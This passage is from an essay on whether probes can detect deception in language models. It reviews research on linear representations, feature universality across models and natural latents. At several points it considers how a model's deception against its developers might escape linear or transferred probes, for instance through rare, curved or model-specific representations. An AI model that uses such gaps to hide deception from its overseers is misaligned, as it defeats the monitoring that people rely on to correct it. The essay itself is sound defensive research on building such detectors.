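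Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They added a direction to the activations to flip the owner of a piece, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. So "mine" and "yours" seem to be the categories the network uses. In hindsight they are sensible, since the rules are the same for both players, but the earlier researchers had no reason to doubt black and white. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

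This story offers only limited reassurance. The claim that networks are linear once we find the right features can't fail if we may choose the features after seeing the activations, because we can always choose ones that are linear. We can't choose the category for a deception detector this way, because it is fixed by what we are worried about. Nanda and colleagues could also try new labels easily, because the true state of the board is known for every game.

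Even here, the directions that read the board very accurately in the opening became less reliable towards the end of the game. By then, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty, but they couldn't say whether it stops computing the exact board for that reason or because the board is too hard to compute.

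### Codes that are not directions

Relabelling gave a linear account of the representations in Othello, but so far it has not done so in some other cases. The clearest comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single list of numbers that serves as their memory. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30, and studied how the networks kept track of each token's position. The smallest networks, with memories of 48 and 64 numbers, repeated the whole sequence correctly at least 95% of the time.

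Csordás and colleagues tested the natural guess that each position has its own subspace. They swapped the contents of a supposed subspace between two sequences and checked whether the output changed in the right place. This worked 91% of the time for networks of size 512 and always for size 1,024, but never for the two smallest sizes. Those networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. An intervention built on that idea succeeded 83% and 87% of the time in the two smallest sizes. The researchers call this an onion representation because it has to be peeled to be read.

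A toy version shows why a linear probe fails. Token a is the vector (1, 0), token b is (0, 1), and the memory holds the first token's vector plus a tenth of the second's.

| Sequence | Memory |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

A linear probe for "the second token is a" has to score (1.1, 0) above (1, 0.1), which requires w₁ > w₂. It also has to score (0.1, 1) above (1, 0.1), which requires w₂ > w₁, so no weights can satisfy both conditions. One can read this memory by taking the larger entry as the first token, subtracting 1 from that entry, and checking what is left.

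The toy memory satisfies Garg and colleagues' definition of linear storage, since it is a sum of vectors, one for each combination of token and position. But it doesn't fit Elhage's wording, because "a in first place" and "a in second place" share a direction and differ only in length. So a network can store features approximately linearly even when linear access fails completely. When Csordás and colleagues trained probes on networks of size 64, the linear probe did badly, and so did a more flexible probe, a small neural network trained to read all positions at once. Only probes that decoded one token at a time and used it to find the next did well.

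The onion code has appeared only in small recurrent networks trained to remember things in order, and nobody has shown it in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues think the pressure behind it might exist in language models too, since they also have far more features than dimensions. This worry is reasonable but untested.

The other counterexamples do come from transformers, and Lee and colleagues collect them in their survey.

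| Feature | Models | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Circle |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Spiral |
| Chemical elements in the periodic table | Llama 3 70B | Spiral |
| Uncommon relations, such as company and CEO | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | No linear map found |

Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found the circles, presented them as features that no single direction can capture. But Elhage's hypothesis combines two ideas, that features are directions and that each feature has one dimension. The circles contradict only the second, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, argued in 2024 that the idea about directions is more significant.

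The reply only partly helps a detector. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Its neighbours have a first coordinate of about 0.62, so a linear probe with w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. But a straight line can only cut off days that are next to one another, so no linear probe for "Monday or Thursday" can work on this plane, although a detector that calculates the angle from both projections could identify them easily. If a model arranged its forms of deception around a similar curve, with honest behaviour in between, a linear probe could catch one form but would have to miss another. The same reply applies to a spiral, which also fits into a few dimensions.

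I doubt that circles and spirals bear on deception very directly. Days and months repeat, and numbers and elements come in an order, so these shapes match the structure of what they represent. Deception has no obvious cycle or order. But the shapes do show that training can produce curved representations in ordinary language models, so we can't assume straight ones.

Jack Merullo and colleagues' work on relations seems to me more relevant. For a relation such as "the capital of", they looked for one matrix W and one vector b that turn the activation for a subject into the activation for the matching object:

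h(object) = W h(subject) + b.

Such a map tended to exist only when the subject and object often appeared together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. Earlier work had found that the relation between companies and their CEOs had no good linear map, even though the model had learned the facts well. So a model can learn and use a fact without storing it in this linear form.

If something similar held for other features, those that appear often in the training data would be the most likely to be linear. Training text contains many examples of people lying to one another, but far fewer of an AI model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own. It would therefore be unsurprising to find a direction for lies in general, but less certain that there is one for the kind of deception that worries us most. This is a long extrapolation, because the finding is a correlation and concerns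 relations between pairs of things. Lee and colleagues describe whether frequency is the cause as an open question.

### Allowing any reader

Linear probes can miss features that are present. One response is to give up linearity and claim only that some probe, linear or not, can detect deception. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with this kind of response. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing an activation alters the output exactly as changing the matching variable would. They usually allow only linear maps. The paper proves that if any invertible map is allowed, every network counts as implementing every algorithm for its task.

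The theorem has five assumptions. First, the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can. Second, different inputs give different activations at every layer. Third, every output is reachable from every layer. Fourth, the network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order. Fifth, the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that all five are reasonable, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second if we ignore rounding.

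The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than their theorem, since the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just as Kristi is giving something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tried to match it to Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A flexible nonlinear map achieved a perfect match with models of every size before any training, when their weights were still random, so the match came from the map and not from anything the models had learned. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the trained model, and how well they matched roughly followed how well the model did the task.

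Probes have the same problem. A probe with no limit on what it can compute could work out whether a reply is deceptive from any activation that preserves the conversation. It could do the same for any other label that depends only on the input and the model, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters, and it could also succeed on a network with random weights. The claim that some probe can detect deception is therefore true of practically any network, so we can't use it to learn how a network stores information.

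Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as an existence proof that relies on a form of extreme overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In a further experiment, they fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the match did not hold. A flexible deception detector could fail in the same way, by fitting every deceptive episode in the labelled data but missing one that involves a new subject.

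Flexible maps don't always succeed either. On a task about comparing pairs of vectors, Sutter and colleagues tried to match an algorithm that copies the first input, and even their nonlinear map reached only about 50% accuracy. They think the map was too small. The small neural network that couldn't read the onion memory failed in a similar way. A moderately flexible map can therefore compute things the model never did and still miss some of the model's actual computations. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. They suggest restricting it to linear functions if there is reason to believe a particular feature is linear. Otherwise, one has to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case.

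This leaves room for families of probes that are broader than linear ones but still restrictive enough that their assumptions could prove false, such as two projections followed by a rule about angles. A useful check for any family is to fit the same kind of probe to a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does as well there, it is probably working out the answer from the input on its own. Linear probes on Othello-GPT pass this check easily, with 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and at most 37% on the random one. A deception probe that passed would be reading something the network had learned in training, but that could still be a feature that merely correlated with deception in the labelled examples.

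## The universality of features across models

The evidence on linearity concerns individual networks. A direction that marks deception in one model can help detect it in another only if the two models represent deception in related ways. The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks represent concepts in related ways.

The hypothesis has become broader over time. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, studying image classifiers, proposed that the same features and circuits (groups of features and the weights connecting them) recur across networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is about whole representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks with different objectives, training data and even types of input, such as images and text, converge toward a shared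 statistical model of reality. Under this hypothesis, the convergence increases as models become more capable.

Olah's version of universality could hold for edge detectors without holding for any of the features a deception probe needs. Huh's version is about how similar models' representations are over many inputs, and it doesn't single out any feature.

### Moving a probe between models

Universality might let researchers reuse a probe on a model whose deception they can't label. Suppose they can label deception in model A but not in model B. They fit a probe w on A. Then they run the same ordinary texts through both models and look for a matrix T that converts B's activations into A's:

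h_A(x) ≈ T h_B(x).

The probe's score on a converted activation is w · T h_B(x), which equals (Tᵀw) · h_B(x). So Tᵀw is a linear probe for B, obtained without any labels from B. This works even if the two models' activations differ in length. If a suitable T existed for every model in a class and carried the deception feature across correctly, one labelled model would be enough for all of them. This would come close to the guarantee with a reader fixed in advance.

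Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, transferred probes between language models, though the probes predicted correctness rather than deception. They fitted each probe on one model to predict whether it would answer a problem correctly, then used the probe to make the same prediction about a second model. The transferred probes averaged 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs, so some information transferred, but the average gain was only about three percentage points. Usama and Chang also cite Youcheng Huang and colleagues, who in 2025 used linear maps to transfer behaviour between language models. Some kinds of information may therefore transfer more easily than others.

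### Two ways to measure similarity

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from similarity scores. To compute these scores, researchers give two models the same inputs, or matching ones such as an image and its caption, and compare how each model arranges them in its activation space. They don't need to match individual entries of the activations between the models.

A local measure tests whether the same inputs are close together in both models. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest inputs in each model, calculates the share that appears in both lists, and averages that share over all inputs.

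Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. For each model, we subtract the average activation and record the dot product K_ij of the activations for every pair of inputs i and j. Then

CKA = Σ K^A_ij K^B_ij / √(Σ (K^A_ij)² · Σ (K^B_ij)²),

where the sums run over all pairs. The score is 1 when the two sets of dot products match up to a common scale. If each activation is a single number, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two models' numbers.

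The two measures can disagree sharply. In this invented example, three models each place six words on a line, and k is 1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| cat | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| dog | 11 | 21 | 15 |
| rose | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| tulip | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Neighbour overlap with A | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Model B keeps every pair together but swaps the animals with the flowers, so its neighbours match A's perfectly while its overall layout doesn't. Model C keeps A's overall order but breaks up most of the pairs.

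Neither score directly measures whether a probe would carry over between models. Stretching one axis of a model's activations can greatly lower CKA, even though a matrix T could undo the stretch exactly. No T works for B in the table, because no straight-line rule turns its numbers into A's.

### Do better models become more alike?

Huh and colleagues based their case mainly on the finding that neighbour overlap between vision and language models rose with the language model's capability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes them as reporting only a "very weak trend" for CKA.

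*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance because they are wider and deeper. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA between two unrelated sets of activations rises with the number of entries per activation. Width barely affects neighbour overlap, since its chance level for k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance.

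To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that images no longer go with their own captions, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of chance scores. They take a high percentile of it, typically the 95th, as a threshold τ, and convert the observed score s into

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

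or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured with neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that models converge on the global arrangement. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

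*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure also kept its upward trend after calibration, and the trend weakened when the distances had to agree as well. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds less global evidence than it seems to.

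Shi and colleagues also question the calibration itself. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers depends on their effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.1 if both effective dimensions are 100 and about 0.3 if both are 300. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model scores higher before calibration but lower after it.

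Something similar happened in three of the four language model families they tested. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their results don't establish it, because two of the families had only three model sizes each and the trends depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, a simpler normalisation changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

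A rising trend is also weak evidence of how similar the models are. When each input's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091 on 256 images, or less than one neighbour in ten, and 0.0085 on 16,384. Both values are above chance, and some of the fall is expected, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test finer.

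A deception probe would be transferred between language models, which have more in common. Usama and Chang compared 14 of them on 800 reasoning problems and found an average neighbour overlap of 0.435 and an average CKA of 0.612. The same models scored higher before training, at 0.592 and 0.864. The untrained overlap can't be a chance effect of the kind Gröger and colleagues remove, because chance would give less than 0.01. Perhaps untrained transformers mostly mix their inputs in similar ways, so prompts that look alike stay close in all of them.

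Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less similar. I would be cautious about the size of this effect. Elsewhere in the study, trained models have a CKA of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, so the comparison may depend heavily on which layers and problems are averaged. Still, similarity between trained models is weak evidence of shared learned features if untrained models are just as similar. Checking this requires a comparison with models that have random weights, like the one that revealed overly flexible probes, because shuffling the inputs is not enough.

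### Equal outputs and different internals

Theory might do better than similarity scores, since there is a condition under which two models must have matching representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models whose last layer follows the softmax equation given earlier, with f(x) as the final activation and one vector for each output. Earlier work proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities to every output on every input, then

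f(x) = A f′(x)

for some invertible matrix A. The theorem also requires diversity, meaning that neither the activations nor the output vectors are confined to a smaller subspace. Under these conditions, linear probes carry over exactly from one model to the other.

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that they don't when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that weights the difference on each output by that output's probability. In their construction, the activations form one cluster for each correct output, and each cluster is closest in angle to its own output's vector. The second model arranges the same clusters differently, much as model B in the earlier table swapped the animals with the flowers.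 Its output vectors move with the clusters, so each input still gets the same answer.

If all the output vectors then become longer, both models become almost certain of these answers. The other outputs, whose small probabilities depend on how the clusters are arranged, then barely affect the divergence between the models. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The activations did not change, and their average canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related them perfectly, never rose above 0.001. So when each input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without any linear map relating their activations.

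Similarly, clusters can trade places in ordinary training without anyone designing them to. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with two-dimensional activations. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was 0.55. This result doesn't demonstrate the theorem, because the divergence between the two models was above 1.

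Nielsen and colleagues also obtain a positive result by defining a stricter distance between models, which compares log-probabilities and so gives unlikely outputs much more influence. If two models are within ε on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in an activation. Dissimilarity is zero for a perfect match and close to 1 for unrelated representations, so the bound is only informative when ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.000125 for an activation with 4,000 entries. The image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the worst case may be less common in large models.

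All of this concerns the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues say the corresponding problem is open for earlier layers, where probes usually work best. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example of how much those layers can differ between networks. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so one picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, and the networks that drew them, by choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a second network of the same layout to draw the same skull.

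Kumar and colleagues compared an evolved network and a trained network that produced identical-looking pictures. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth in the picture. The trained network showed no symmetry until its output layer, and changing any one of its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, which also affect things they should not. If a language model represented deception this way, a probe that worked in one context could fail in another, even within the same model.

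Small networks that each draw one picture are very different from language models, and Kumar and colleagues extend their findings to language models as an analogy. They also compare evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent, so their results don't show how much two networks trained by gradient descent would differ. But the example does show that networks with the same outputs don't always have similarly organised internals.

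Some differences between models do not prevent a probe from being transferred from one to the other. If a model computes its output as W h(x), then replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix V. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks that allowed this substitution. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they used. With the penalty, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. With or without the penalty, a matrix T could undo V, so two models can look dissimilar and still share linear probes once T is applied. Rearranged clusters are a more serious problem because no matrix can undo them.

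### Agreement about inputs and agreement about intentions

Suppose universality held perfectly, so that h_A(x) = T h_B(x) for every input x. The moved probe's score on B would then be

w · T h_B(x) = w · h_A(x),

which is just A's own score on the same text. If A is honest on that text and B is deceptive, an accurate probe for A will report that B is honest. A detector needs the two models to store deception in matching ways while differing in when they deceive. Similarity scores measure something else, namely whether the models respond alike to the same inputs.

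Fitting T on ordinary texts doesn't avoid this problem. Let B's activations be (u, v), where u describes the text and v is 1 when B is deceiving and 0 otherwise. If B is honest on all the texts used for the fit, v is always 0, so the column of T that multiplies v can take any values without changing the fit. The moved probe's weight on v is therefore arbitrary. To determine it, we would need texts on which we know B is deceiving.

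Usama and Chang's results suggest that models are more alike in how they represent their inputs than in how they use them. They divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models (CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In a separate analysis of the middle layers, CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). An intention to deceive concerns what the model will say, so it could well belong to the part of the computation where models differ most, although nobody has tested this.

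Two models can have a very high average similarity even if their representations of one feature are completely different. Suppose each activation has two uncorrelated entries, one for the topic with a variance of 1 and one for deception with a variance of 0.01. If the two models have identical topic entries but unrelated deception entries, their CKA is 1/1.0001, or about 0.9999. A linear probe can still recover the deception entry perfectly in the model it was fitted on by giving it a large weight. Neighbour overlap can also miss differences in rare cases. If ten inputs out of 10,000 are deceptive and none of their neighbours match, they lower the average by only 0.001.

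Models may also differ most in how they represent rare things. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, and found that the neighbours of common English words were more similar across the two kinds of model than those of rare words. They attribute this to noise from scarce training data. Extending this from words to features is a considerable leap, but if it holds, universality would be least reliable for rare kinds of deception, as suggested earlier for linearity.

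Finally, a state that matches across two models could represent something other than deception in both. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked why a mental state caused by both dogs and badly lit horses should represent dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't settle what a state represents, and that we need to know what each state does within its own model. For example, two models might share a state that is active both when they deceive someone and when they write a character who lies. A probe for that state could transfer perfectly from one model to the other and still flag honest fiction as deception in both.

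## The natural abstractions hypothesis and the natural latents theorem

Universality is only about similarity between networks. Even if every network stored the same features, those features could fail to match human concepts, a problem called ontology mismatch. There might then be nothing inside any of the networks that corresponds to the question "is this model deceiving anyone?" The natural abstractions hypothesis would make such mismatches rare, because it holds that different learners, including humans, converge on the same abstractions.

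### Three claims in one

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
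- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's main explanation for such summaries is chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction.

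Abstractability and human-compatibility are empirical claims, because the world might not have had small summaries, or people might have used other concepts. Wentworth calls convergence "a more mathematical claim" because he hoped to prove which learners will acquire which summaries in which environments. He expected to need experiments too, at least to work out what the theorems should be.

Wentworth planned an experiment for each claim. The first was to simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much of the information about one part is relevant to distant parts. The second was to check whether people would recognise that information as a familiar concept. To test convergence, he wanted to train a network in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside the network. His long-term aim was an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and presents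 them in a standard form. This was difficult because the obvious calculation involves integrals over an enormous number of variables. In 2022 he reported that an attempt on the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, had basically failed. A related attempt on an image-generating network had gone well, but he had not written up either.

A deception detector would benefit most from human-compatibility and convergence, which together imply that a capable model has many concepts we would recognise, but not that deception is one of them.

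### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about the narrower question of when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another agent's. A latent is a variable in an agent's model of the world that the agent does not observe directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements from two places or two times. Alice's model has the latent Λ_A, and Bob's has Λ_B.

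The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables, whatever else they disagree on:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Once we know the latent, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

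The last condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Her latent is redundant if we can work it out from either observable alone, so that

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The theorem states that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

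Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, and let Alice's latent be the temperature. Her latent is redundant because either region alone gives a precise estimate of the temperature. It also mediates between the regions because, given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about the motions in the other. Bob may have no concept of temperature and might instead track the velocity of every molecule in the first region. His latent still determines the temperature, which can be calculated from the average kinetic energy of those molecules.

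When the conditions hold exactly, the proof that a natural latent is enough can be short. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, in Bob's model as in Alice's, because the two models agree about the observables. Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. For example, if each were 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his. The same argument shows that any mediator determines any redundant variable.

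No weaker condition is enough, because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ counts as a mediator, since once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. A guarantee can cover this case only if Alice's latent is a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

A small example has three fair coin flips, s, a and b. The first observable is the pair (s, a) and the second is (s, b), so they share only s.

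| Latent | Does it mediate? | Does X₁ determine it? | Does X₂ determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (s, a) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (s, b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| A constant | No | Yes | Yes |

Only s is natural. If Alice uses (s, a) and Bob uses (s, b), they make identical predictions about the observables, but neither can express the other's latent. If Alice switches to s, Bob's latent determines hers, but not the reverse. They are guaranteed to be able to translate in both directions only if both latents are natural, in which case the latents are the same up to relabelling.

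Some pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. Suppose two fair coins land the same way 90% of the time. All four outcomes are possible, so the only thing we can determine with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins tend to match. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity is always equal in both observables and the observables are otherwise independent.

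### The coin example and its error

Exact natural latents are rare, since even two regions of a gas give slightly different temperature estimates. The theorem therefore has an approximate version, with errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has one bit and a certain outcome has none. The mediation error is how far the observables are from being independent given the mediator, as measured by KL divergence. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one observable. With two observables, the mediator leaves at most

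(mediation error) + 2 × (redundancy error)

bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, the bias is the mediator, and the first batch's median is the redundant variable.

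The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but it may not if the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

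In their rough check, a thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possibilities, and the doubt there is roughly one bit, so the error is about 0.06 bits overall. A direct calculation that treats the number of heads as normally distributed shows that someone who knows the bias has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the median. The guarantee is therefore correct but about three times larger than it needs to be.

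An error of 0.12 bits is far too large for the theorem to be informative about a rare event. A yes-or-no variable that is true once in 10,000 cases, as deception was in the earlier example of false alarms, has a total entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so a guarantee of "at most 0.12 bits" would hold even if Bob's latent contained no information about it. The same holds for any yes-or-no variable that is true in less than about 1.6% of cases. The theorem could still be informative about a rare event if the errors were much smaller.

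### What the translation leaves undone

Suppose Alice is a developer, her natural latent is the feature she wants to detect, and Bob is a network. The theorem then implies that some function maps Bob's latents to the feature. This is not enough to give Alice a tool that reads the feature from the network, for several reasons.

The function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be too hard to compute. If Bob's latent is the product of two large primes and Alice's is the smaller prime, his determines hers, but nobody knows a practical way to compute hers from his with an ordinary computer. In the earlier, milder example of a model that lies when two entries differ, the function is easy to compute but not linear. The theorem concerns only information, so it cannot establish the format condition for any restricted family of readers.

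The theorem's guarantee requires little of a network. When Bob uses X₁ as his latent, translating it into Alice's latent means working hers out from the raw data, with no help from Bob. A network that merely kept a copy of its input could satisfy the theorem in the same way, so the guarantee has the same problem as unrestricted probes.

Latents are also variables in a probability model, whereas a network consists of weights and activations. To apply the theorem, one would have to show that a particular set of activations mediates between the chosen observables. In principle, one could test this by checking whether the observables are independent given the activations. Without such a test, the theorem doesn't show which layer or position the latent is in, or even that it is in the activations.

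For a given pair of observables, all exact natural latents are the same up to relabelling, so a researcher who found one would not have to choose among different candidates. But the researcher must first know which observables to use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. A developer would still need labelled examples or some other way to connect the word "deception" to a particular latent.

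The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions could also be a problem for capable models. A model that predicts some part of the world better than people do doesn't agree with them about it, so the theorem doesn't cover human concepts for that part. The two could still agree about simpler observables, and Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on the pair of observables in question. Small disagreements might not matter much, because a lemma in the paper shows that if one distribution factorises in a certain way, any nearby distribution does so approximately.

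People often want to use the hypothesis to elicit what a model knows but its human questioners do not. A guarantee that a translation exists would be a good start, but someone would still have to find it.

### How much the mathematics supports

The theorem assumes that a natural latent exists and derives consequences from that. It does not show that natural latents are common in the world or that human concepts are among them, so abstractability and human-compatibility are still empirical claims, as they were in 2021.

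The theorem bears on convergence indirectly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will therefore tend to represent natural latents, since anything larger wastes capacity. A system that must cope with unreliable inputs has a different reason to track them, because it can recover them from several inputs. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds natural latents or shown how much data it would need.

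Wentworth and Lorell also cite empirical evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Neural networks contain a lot of interpretable structure, and researchers can sometimes merge separate networks into one that works. This is good evidence that some concepts are widely shared. But babies have human brains and grow up among humans, so their quick learning is weak evidence about machines. They also cite Huh and colleagues' work on convergence, where the evidence for a shared global arrangement now looks weaker than it did in 2024.

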